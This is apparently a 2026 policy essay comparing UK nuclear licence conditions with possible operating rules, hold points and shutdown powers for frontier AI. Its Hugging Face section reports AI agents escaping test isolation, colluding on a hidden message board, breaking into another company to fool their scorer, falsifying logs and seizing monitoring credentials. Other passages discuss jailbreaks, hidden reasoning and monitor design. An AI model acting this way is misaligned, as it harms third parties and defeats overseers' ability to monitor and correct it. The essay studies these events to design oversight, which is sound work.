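In 2025, developers' safety frameworks mostly described which capabilities would trigger stronger safeguards. By August 2026, OpenAI had published something closer to operating rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. The rules in the middle column below are illustrative.

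| Subject | Possible operating rule | Closest published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Only vetted organisations may use the model's advanced hacking abilities | OpenAI, 2026: a small group of testers first, then a wider programme for defenders |
| Tools and networks | An agent may reach only the services on an approved list | OpenAI, 2026: stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model |
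| Outgoing data | Traffic must stay too slow for anyone to copy the weights out within a week | Anthropic, 2025: a cap on data leaving the systems that hold its weights |
| Monitoring | A working monitor must cover every agent that has tools | OpenAI, 2026: all training by trial and error, and all tests, that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all use of Astra with tools |
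| Stopping | Work must stop if a monitor fails or nobody can explain an alert in time | OpenAI, 2026: staff should pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false |

The cap on outgoing data is the most like a reactor limit, because a developer can calculate its effect. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the connection carries at most one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 12 days. A thief could copy them faster only by compressing the file, getting round the cap or finding another way out. A developer could add a margin by setting the cap at a quarter of the rate its security team could tolerate.

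OpenAI's monitoring rule is also measurable. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It did not say what share of its total computing power is monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

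The 30-minute rule rightly puts the burden of proof on staff, since work stops unless they can show that the alert is false. But OpenAI allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could keep acting for about an hour after the system first detects its behaviour. A nuclear licensee would have to show in its safety case that nothing irreversible could happen in that hour. OpenAI's staff are only "expected" to pause, and the company can change the rule at any time. Under LC 23, the limit would bind the company, and the regulator could stop it from changing the limit without approval.

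For Astra's customers, a monitor stops suspicious activity automatically. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may then be asked to review the action before the agent continues. This check is weak if the user mainly wants the task finished.

None of these published limits covers a monitor failure. A rule modeled on the one for emergency pumps could let agents continue for an hour without internet access if one of two independent monitors fails, and require them to stop at once if both fail.

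### How many harmful requests get through

A limit on safeguard failures must account for how many people try to defeat the safeguard. OpenAI reports that Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses other filters, so far fewer harmful requests should succeed in practice.

The expected number of successes is the number of harmful attempts multiplied by the failure rate of each layer. The table uses Astra's 8.5% and two hypothetical filters and assumes the layers fail independently.

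| Harmful attempts a month | Model alone | With a filter that misses 1 in 100 | With a filter that misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.0085 |
| 100,000 | 8,500 | 85 | 0.85 |
| 10 million | 850,000 | 8,500 | 85 |

If the safety case allows one successful attempt a month, the first filter is good enough for 1,000 attempts a month but far too weak for 100,000. The same filter can become inadequate just because the service has grown, so an operating rule should limit expected successes rather than the failure rate alone. With the first filter, the developer would reach its limit at about 1,200 attempts a month. It would then have to improve the filter, ban more attackers or restrict who can use the model.

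It is optimistic to assume that the model and the filter fail independently. If half the requests that fool the model also fool the filter, 1,000 attempts produce about 43 successes instead of fewer than one. The failure rate can also rise suddenly when someone publishes a new jailbreak. Attackers can also keep trying, and eight independent attempts against the model alone would have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

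Low failure rates are also hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a filter misses no more than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a miss. The tests would have to resemble real attacks, including those that use methods not yet invented. The developer must also estimate how many harmful attempts it receives, although it can count only the ones it notices.

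A single tolerable number wouldn't suit every harm, either. One successful request for a fake invoice matters much less than one for a pathogen.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately in isolated computing environments. Instead, many of them found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

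Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Their main aim at Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the effort did not improve their scores.

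Most of the agents' discussion concerned tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that some agents took greater risks as they spent more effort on reasoning. Limiting the time an agent may spend on a task that no model has solved would be an easy operating rule to implement, but it would make the test less useful for finding out what a persistent agent can do.

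The next table applies five possible limits to these events. OpenAI had already restricted internet access and communication between agents, but it had no rule requiring a monitor on this test.

| Limit | When agents or staff first broke it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on separate tasks must not communicate | May, during training | An internal team, in late May |
| Agents must not reach the internet | May, during training | The same team, in late May |
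| Work must stop when isolation fails | Late May, when the work continued | On-call staff considered stopping a test on 27 June and decided not to |
| A monitor must read the agents' reasoning during every test with tools | The start of the July test | Anyone who checked the settings could have |
| Agents must not enter other companies' systems | 9 July | Hugging Face caught its intruders and disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI identified them as its agents on 20 July |

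People inside OpenAI knew about some of the problem weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the alert on 27 June led staff to discover that agents were using the message board to move through the network. In early July, the security team repaired the affected system after an outage, and testing resumed. But OpenAI says the leaders of that response didn't understand why the agents' communication was significant. Agents rebuilt the message board within days.

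LC 23 and LC 7 address this kind of failure. The sighting in May would have breached a limit, and the company would have had to record and investigate it, so the people handling the July outage should have known about it. Under LC 24, the staff on call in June would also have had an instruction to follow. If that instruction had been to stop the test after any unauthorised internet access, they wouldn't have had to judge whether this case was serious enough to stop it.

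OpenAI clearly didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led it to discover what had happened.

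The monitors that might have caught the agents earlier were not running during this test. A developer has good reason to switch off some safeguards when measuring a dangerous ability, since a model that refuses to try will look weaker than it is. But a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning wouldn't have lowered their scores. LC 27 makes no exception for tests, so a licensee whose safety case relied on that monitor could not have started the test without it.

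OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It reached that conclusion after studying the incident, when the problem was easier to spot. The outside investigators can't confirm the claim because the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their report.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta models also escaped test environments, and that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests.

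### Tested physics and systems that act

The AP1000's cooling limit rests on experiments that engineers can repeat, and the behavior of water at a given pressure and temperature doesn't change over time. Some nuclear limits are less secure. Each reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland had a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks, which crack with age. Too much cracking could distort the channels through which control rods drop to shut the reactor down. EDF allowed up to 350 cracked bricks in Reactor 3 and had shown that 700 would be tolerable. An inspection in March 2018 found more than 350 cracked bricks.

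The reactor stayed shut for over two years. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) then allowed about six more months of operation, based on new analysis that 1,331 cracked bricks would be tolerable. In an earlier assessment, ONR had called both original figures "arbitrary", the second being about twice the first. The Ferret reports that in 2024 ONR also found shortfalls in EDF's predictions of cracking at Torness, another Scottish station, but judged the risk tolerable.

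Nuclear limits also involve judgement and uncertain forecasts, but EDF could count cracks in the bricks it inspected and model how a damaged core would move in an earthquake. The margin of 350 bricks gave EDF time to stop before the damage reached a level it hadn't analysed. An AI developer could limit how many agents share a service, but nobody has an analysis showing how many would be too many.

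The developer's evidence comes from evaluations, which may miss what a model can do. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment before July, but the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody had known about. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the test measures a failure that OpenAI already knew to look for.

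An agent can also interfere with the measurements used to enforce its limits. Where inspectors put their cameras has no effect on how graphite cracks, but the agents in July looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were small trials, and the agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But Axios reports that agents also obtained credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A developer can't treat a reading as independent evidence if the agent can change it, so the developer's monitors and logs need to run on systems that the agent can't reach.

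A change in a model's design can also weaken the instrument. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra does part of its reasoning without expressing it in words, which makes the model cheaper to run but worries safety experts who want to monitor it. A developer could comply with a rule that a monitor must read all of a model's written reasoning, even as the model wrote down less and less of the reasoning that mattered. ONR warns inspectors about readings that seem to comply but conceal a breach.

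Nuclear sites calibrate their instruments regularly, and an AI agent's monitor could be tested in a similar way. Inspectors could secretly plant forbidden actions among the agent's ordinary work and record what share the monitor caught. If that share was lower than the safety case assumed, the monitor would no longer count as a working safety mechanism, and a rule like LC 27 would require the developer to stop the agents until it had fixed the monitor.

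## Hold points before training, internal use and release

British nuclear regulation controls the steps leading up to operation as well as operation itself. It does this with hold points, stages at which the licensee must stop until ONR lets it continue. An AI regulator could place hold points at six stages, from the start of a large training run to the publication of a model's weights. Every hold causes delay, and forecasters have had a real case to work from since November 2026, when Anthropic delayed training its next model.

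### How ONR places its hold points

Under LC 19, the licensee proposes the stages of construction and needs ONR's consent only for those that ONR specifies. ONR can also order the licensee to stop partway through a stage.

LC 20 controls design changes during construction much as LC 22 controls changes to a finished plant. Without LC 20, a company could get consent for one design and build another.

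Commissioning tests whether a new plant works as its designers assumed. Under LC 21, qualified people must control and witness the tests and assess the results. The licensee can run the plant for these tests, but it can't begin normal operation until it has considered a test report and a safety case. The safety case must account for every change since construction began and anything the tests revealed.

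LC 30 applies later, when a plant shuts down for planned maintenance or inspection. ONR can require its consent before the licensee starts the plant up again.

ONR doesn't set a hold point before every stage. Its guide for applicants says that safety-related construction typically begins with the first structural concrete, or the first components, of buildings that matter to nuclear safety. ONR chose that point because bad work at that stage could make the plant less safe once it is running. Clearing the ground doesn't count as safety-related construction. ONR also considers, as it did at Hinkley Point C, whether early work could rule out later options and how much confidence it has in the company.

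ONR can also revise or withdraw a consent. An AI regulator would need the same power, because researchers often discover some of a model's capabilities months after its developer finished testing it.

### Before a large training run

A developer that is about to start a large training run has no model to test. It can offer results from smaller models, a forecast of what the larger one will be able to do, and a plan for testing it. These are weak evidence about the model, but there can already be good evidence about the company's precautions. For example, an inspector can test security before training starts by trying to break into the servers that will hold the model.

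Before training starts, every harm from the new model can still be prevented, including theft of its weights and escapes during training. The cost of a hold depends on what else the company can do with its chips. Suppose it has set aside a cluster that costs $10 million a day. A 30-day hold would waste $300 million if the chips stood idle, but much less if the company used them to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

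*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could introduce this hold gradually. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more capable, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a safety case, covering the model's expected capabilities and risks, the security around it and the plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the assessment or carry it out themselves.

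Eventually, a training run would need the regulator's approval before it began, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. Companies that refused oversight would lose the right to build up large stocks of advanced chips. Belfield expects the extra burden to be small, because few companies can afford a frontier run and those companies already assess risks when planning one.

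The gradual approach would let officials read several risk assessments before they had to refuse one, so they could learn which kinds of evidence had predicted a model's behaviour. But the government would have to move from one step to the next in time. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and says the scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms removed that need.

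Security may be the best reason to hold a run at this stage. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels and reports that in 2024 no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. A regulator could refuse consent until the company had reached a specified level, without predicting anything about the model.

### During training

During training, the developer can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. It also has a record of how the model used any tools it practised with. A regulator could schedule holds in advance, for instance after each quarter of the planned computation, and add one whenever something unexpected happened.

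In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that agents in training had reached the internet. A hold at that point would have come about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The weights already exist during training, so a thief could take them, but the developer can still stop the model from becoming more capable.

Pausing loses little of the completed work, because training can resume from the last checkpoint. The main expense is the idle cluster, which is harder to find other work for at short notice during a run than before it starts. A rule like LC 20 would also be useful here, because it would require a developer that changed its training data or method during a run to check that its original risk assessment still applied.

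### Before internal use

When training ends, the developer can test the actual model as thoroughly as it likes, but it still doesn't know how the model will behave over weeks of ordinary work with access to the company's code and passwords. A hold before internal use could prevent the model from sabotaging that work or copying its own weights to an outside computer. Staff would keep using the previous model during the hold, so the company would lose only the benefit of the new model's improvements for that period.

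Under LC 21, a nuclear licensee can run a new plant to test it before getting permission for normal operation. A similar exception for AI developers would be sensible, letting them run a new model for safety tests but not for other work.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to enforce this. The developer would file a hash with an auditor, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the developer couldn't file one version and use another. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named version early, for instance to counter another model that was already doing damage.

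The wait wouldn't stop the developer from training the model further. annawang worries that if it did, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing. A hash identifies a model but doesn't reveal whether staff are secretly using it, so the auditor would also need access to the company's usage logs.

### Before a model helps build its successor

A developer could let a new model answer staff emails but not let it do research on the next model. If the regulator required a separate permission for each use, the developer could show several weeks of records from ordinary internal work when it applied for the second. Those records might reveal faults that short tests had missed.

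The hold before internal use could stop a flaw in one model from passing into the next, for instance through training data the first model wrote. It could also keep AI research from moving too fast for people to check the results. Delay at this stage sets back development more than delay at any other, because a better research assistant would have helped developers build every later model sooner.

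Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a wait at this point. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes his proposal that companies shouldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the period much longer. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", according to Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

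### Before public release and before publishing the weights

By the time a developer is ready to release a model, it should have records of internal use, results from outside testers and measurements of how well its safeguards work. A hold at this point can still prevent misuse by the public. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can restrict or withdraw the model after release, so a mistake is less permanent. Waiting costs the developer sales and can leave customers less safe if they would have used the model to find flaws in their own software.

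In Belfield's scheme, a regulator who wasn't satisfied at this stage could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of rejecting the model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also require approval before release.

Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it. This gives officials time to test the model and warn the agencies that would have to deal with an attack. But the order itself gives officials no power to make a developer wait for their conclusions. Thirty days is also a third of the time ONR usually allows for a decision, and the developer may have been using the model internally for months before the 30 days begin.

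Publishing the weights should require a separate permission, because nobody can take them back. The developer could first offer the model from its own servers and collect months of evidence about how people misuse it. The regulator would have to assess the model as though it had no safeguards, since Qi and colleagues showed how cheaply someone can remove them. The developer may lose little from the delay if it can sell access in the meantime. The delay would do more harm to outside researchers and small firms that wanted to run or adapt the model themselves.

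### Anthropic's two holds

In November 2026 Anthropic placed two holds on itself. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to better secure its model weights and to improve its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend. It moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Customers could still use its existing models.

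In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't good enough, but nine months later it delayed a training run for much the same reason. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had reached. This resembles a nuclear hold point before construction, except that Anthropic itself set the standard and will decide when it has met it.

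The other hold is a short version of Amodei's proposed wait. Häggström (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic, as an experiment, won't use a new frontier model for research into more capable models for the first 14 days after training it.

The table gives estimates of how long these holds, and the longer wait Amodei wants for the whole industry, would delay more advanced AI. The estimates assume that the waits apply to every new model.

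| Hold | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before use in AI research | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks (Lifland). Superintelligence: 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait before use in AI research | Superintelligence: 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
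| 60- to 90-day wait before use in AI research | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the January run can use better methods than a November run could have. The delay also happens only once, whereas the 14-day wait recurs with each new model. Even the repeated wait has a limited effect, as Gould and Bostock explain, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

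All these estimates come from the same model of AI progress, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. The model has also recently been wrong about the pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's estimates implied for November.

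Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of its Claude models once AI begins improving itself, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

Anthropic said the six-week delay was meant to protect weights that didn't exist yet. If better security prevents a theft, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it barely postpones dangerous capabilities.

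*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for this view. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured. But they suggest that a regulator should ask what the company will do during a hold before imposing one.

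### The arithmetic of delay

If a measure of capability doubles every D days, a hold of h days that stops all progress leaves that measure lower by a factor of 2^(h/D) than it would otherwise have been. If D is 120, the factor is about 1.2 for a 30-day hold and about 8 for a one-year hold.

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR revised its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. At that rate, a 30-day hold would leave a company with a model that could finish tasks of about eight and a half hours on the date it had expected one that could finish ten-hour tasks.

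METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, so the doubling time may now be shorter. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to three times. The last column below shows what would happen if the doubling time halved.

| Length of hold | Growth forgone if D is 131 days | Growth forgone if D is 65 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 times | 1.16 times |
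| 30 days | 1.17 times | 1.38 times |
| Six weeks | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 90 days | 1.61 times | 2.6 times |
| One year | 6.9 times | 49 times |

METR's doubling time is fairly robust to how one analyses the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the doubling time, D, is between 118 and 144 days, a 30-day hold forgoes growth in time horizon by a factor of 1.16 to 1.19, while a year's hold forgoes a factor of 5.8 to 8.5. Small errors in D therefore matter little for short holds but a lot for long ones.

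There is more doubt about whether the measure reflects useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data showed and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap was growing. If Naam is right, capability at real work doubles more slowly than the chart implies, and a hold sets a developer back less. METR's own researchers also warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

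The formula overstates the loss from most holds because it assumes everyone stops work during them. A 30-day hold before each public release would keep customers a month behind, but the company's research could continue at nearly its old pace. Customers would be behind by the same factor of 1.17 after ten models as after one.

A hold that delays the start of work on each new generation sets a company back more. Suppose that a generation takes 131 days and doubles the time horizon. If nobody could do anything useful during a 30-day hold, each generation would take 161 days. Compared with having no holds, the company's time horizon would be shorter by a factor of about 1.4 after a year and about 2 after two years. In practice the company would use the hold to prepare, so the loss would be smaller. A regulator could reduce it further by reviewing the plans for the next run while the company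 was finishing the current one.

### Holding one company or all of them

If only one company holds its work, it also loses ground to its rivals. In the essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the leader is 30 days ahead and holds all its work for 42 days. Its nearest rival catches up after 30 days, so the hold delays the frontier by only 30 days, and the former leader ends up 12 days behind. A hold on one company can't delay the frontier by more than that company's lead, and doesn't delay it at all if the company wasn't leading.

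This is why many people in the industry want a collective arrangement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

If one regulator delayed every American developer equally, none would fall behind another, though all their customers would wait. The developers could still lose ground to China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If each of the next six generations of models were held for 30 days, and the holds delayed all other work, they would use up about six months of that lead.

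In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that the American lead is larger than it looks, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American work. If so, they would also slow down when American companies did. Lifland, however, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

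Holds that depend on a regulator's decision can also delay some developers longer than others. If the regulator cleared one developer in 30 days and its rival in 90, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete would grow by a factor of almost 1.4 in the extra 60 days, at METR's doubling time. ONR seldom has this problem, because few nuclear companies are racing each other to start a reactor. An AI regulator would need published deadlines, and perhaps a rule against letting one developer's application wait behind another's.

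### Waiting for a date or for evidence

A British hold point ends when the licensee has satisfied ONR, whereas a fixed wait ends on the same day for everyone. Westover prefers a fixed wait for AI because, he argues, nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to make judgements without a principled basis, under strong pressure to let the company continue. The company might then carry on just as dangerously with official approval.

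He also thinks that blocking dangerous deployments would come too late, because thieves could steal a company's methods before it deployed anything. As a stopgap, he suggests that nobody should use a model less than six months old for AI research. At METR's doubling time, the newest models would have time horizons about 2.6 times as long as those of the models researchers could use.

The point about theft is a good argument for an earlier hold, before training, with security among the requirements. The point about safety cases is harder to answer, since it applies to any regulator that has to decide whether evidence is adequate. But a fixed wait also has a serious weakness, because if a model fails an important test on the tenth day of a 14-day wait, the wait alone doesn't stop the company from using it four days later.

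A law could combine the two by setting a minimum wait and letting the regulator extend it if the evidence is poor, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. He also wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release when the risk to the public is unacceptable, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports that power but doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

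If an AI regulator chose its hold points as ONR does, it probably wouldn't require consent at all six stages. The strongest candidates for consent are the start of a large training run, the use of a model to build its successor, and the publication of weights, because mistakes there are the hardest to correct. Lifland's estimate suggests that a hold before training would delay progress very little, so the regulator could insist on good security without slowing developers much. The hold before a model helps build its successor would cause the most delay and needs the clearest time limits. For ordinary internal use and for release from the company's own servers, a short minimum wait might be enough, provided the regulator received the test results and could extend the wait.

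## The power to stop a model, and how it was used in June 2026

A hold point prevents work from starting, but a regulator also needs a way to stop something already running, because some dangers appear only in use. ONR can do this under Licence Condition 31 (LC 31). In June 2026 the American government did something similar to Anthropic's newest models, using a law Congress wrote to govern exports.

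### A short condition and what surrounds it

Under LC 31, ONR can direct a licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process on its site within a period ONR chooses. The licensee can't start it again without ONR's consent. ONR can also revise or withdraw the direction, wholly or in part.

The condition sets no threshold of danger and doesn't oblige ONR to give reasons. By itself, it would let an official close a power station arbitrarily, but other safeguards make that unlikely. Each site has a lead inspector, so ONR normally knows the plant before any trouble starts. The safety case also gives the two sides specific claims to argue about. The *ONR Enforcement Policy Statement* (2020) calls it essential to investigate before taking enforcement action, and directs inspectors to act in proportion to the risk and treat similar cases alike.

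A licensee can challenge a direction inside ONR, but only by arguing that ONR broke its own procedures or the code that binds British regulators. ONR's *Decision Review and Appeals Process* (2023) gives the company 21 working days to apply for a formal review, and the Chief Nuclear Inspector normally decides within 60. After that the company can seek judicial review, in which a judge considers only whether the decision was lawful. A company has a better appeal against a prohibition notice, the ordinary order to stop dangerous work, because an employment tribunal can cancel one.

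ONR says shutdown directions are uncommon. A licensee that has broken an operating rule should already have acted without being told to, and ONR can often get what it wants by withholding its next consent.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got round some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

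The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its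 users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

Anthropic complied but disagreed publicly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said it had seen the technique find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

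On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would restore access and who would decide. Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

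Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, restoring access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and allowing Anthropic's foreign staff to use it, but Fable stayed off. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day. Lutnick's public explanation was that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

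### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. All of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. If that is right, the shutdown took away very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence against it.

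One version of the officials' worry is still reasonable. Because the two models are the same underneath, only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. A small gap in those safeguards might lead to a larger one, and an official can't rule that out in a few days. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though nobody had found one for Fable by the end of June.

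The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score higher on effort, since it seems to have needed little more than an ordinary request.

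Anthropic said when it launched Fable that perfect safeguards weren't possible, so a safety case would have required it to specify in advance which failures it expected and why the remaining risk was tolerable. An inspector could then have asked whether those failures included Amazon's method. Anthropic, rather than the government, would also have had the burden of proof.

### Export law as an off switch

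Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One covers items that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that using these grounds for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person is unprecedented.

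It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but not the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

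The government might answer that a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules don't count showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, however, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

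The process also had few checks. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

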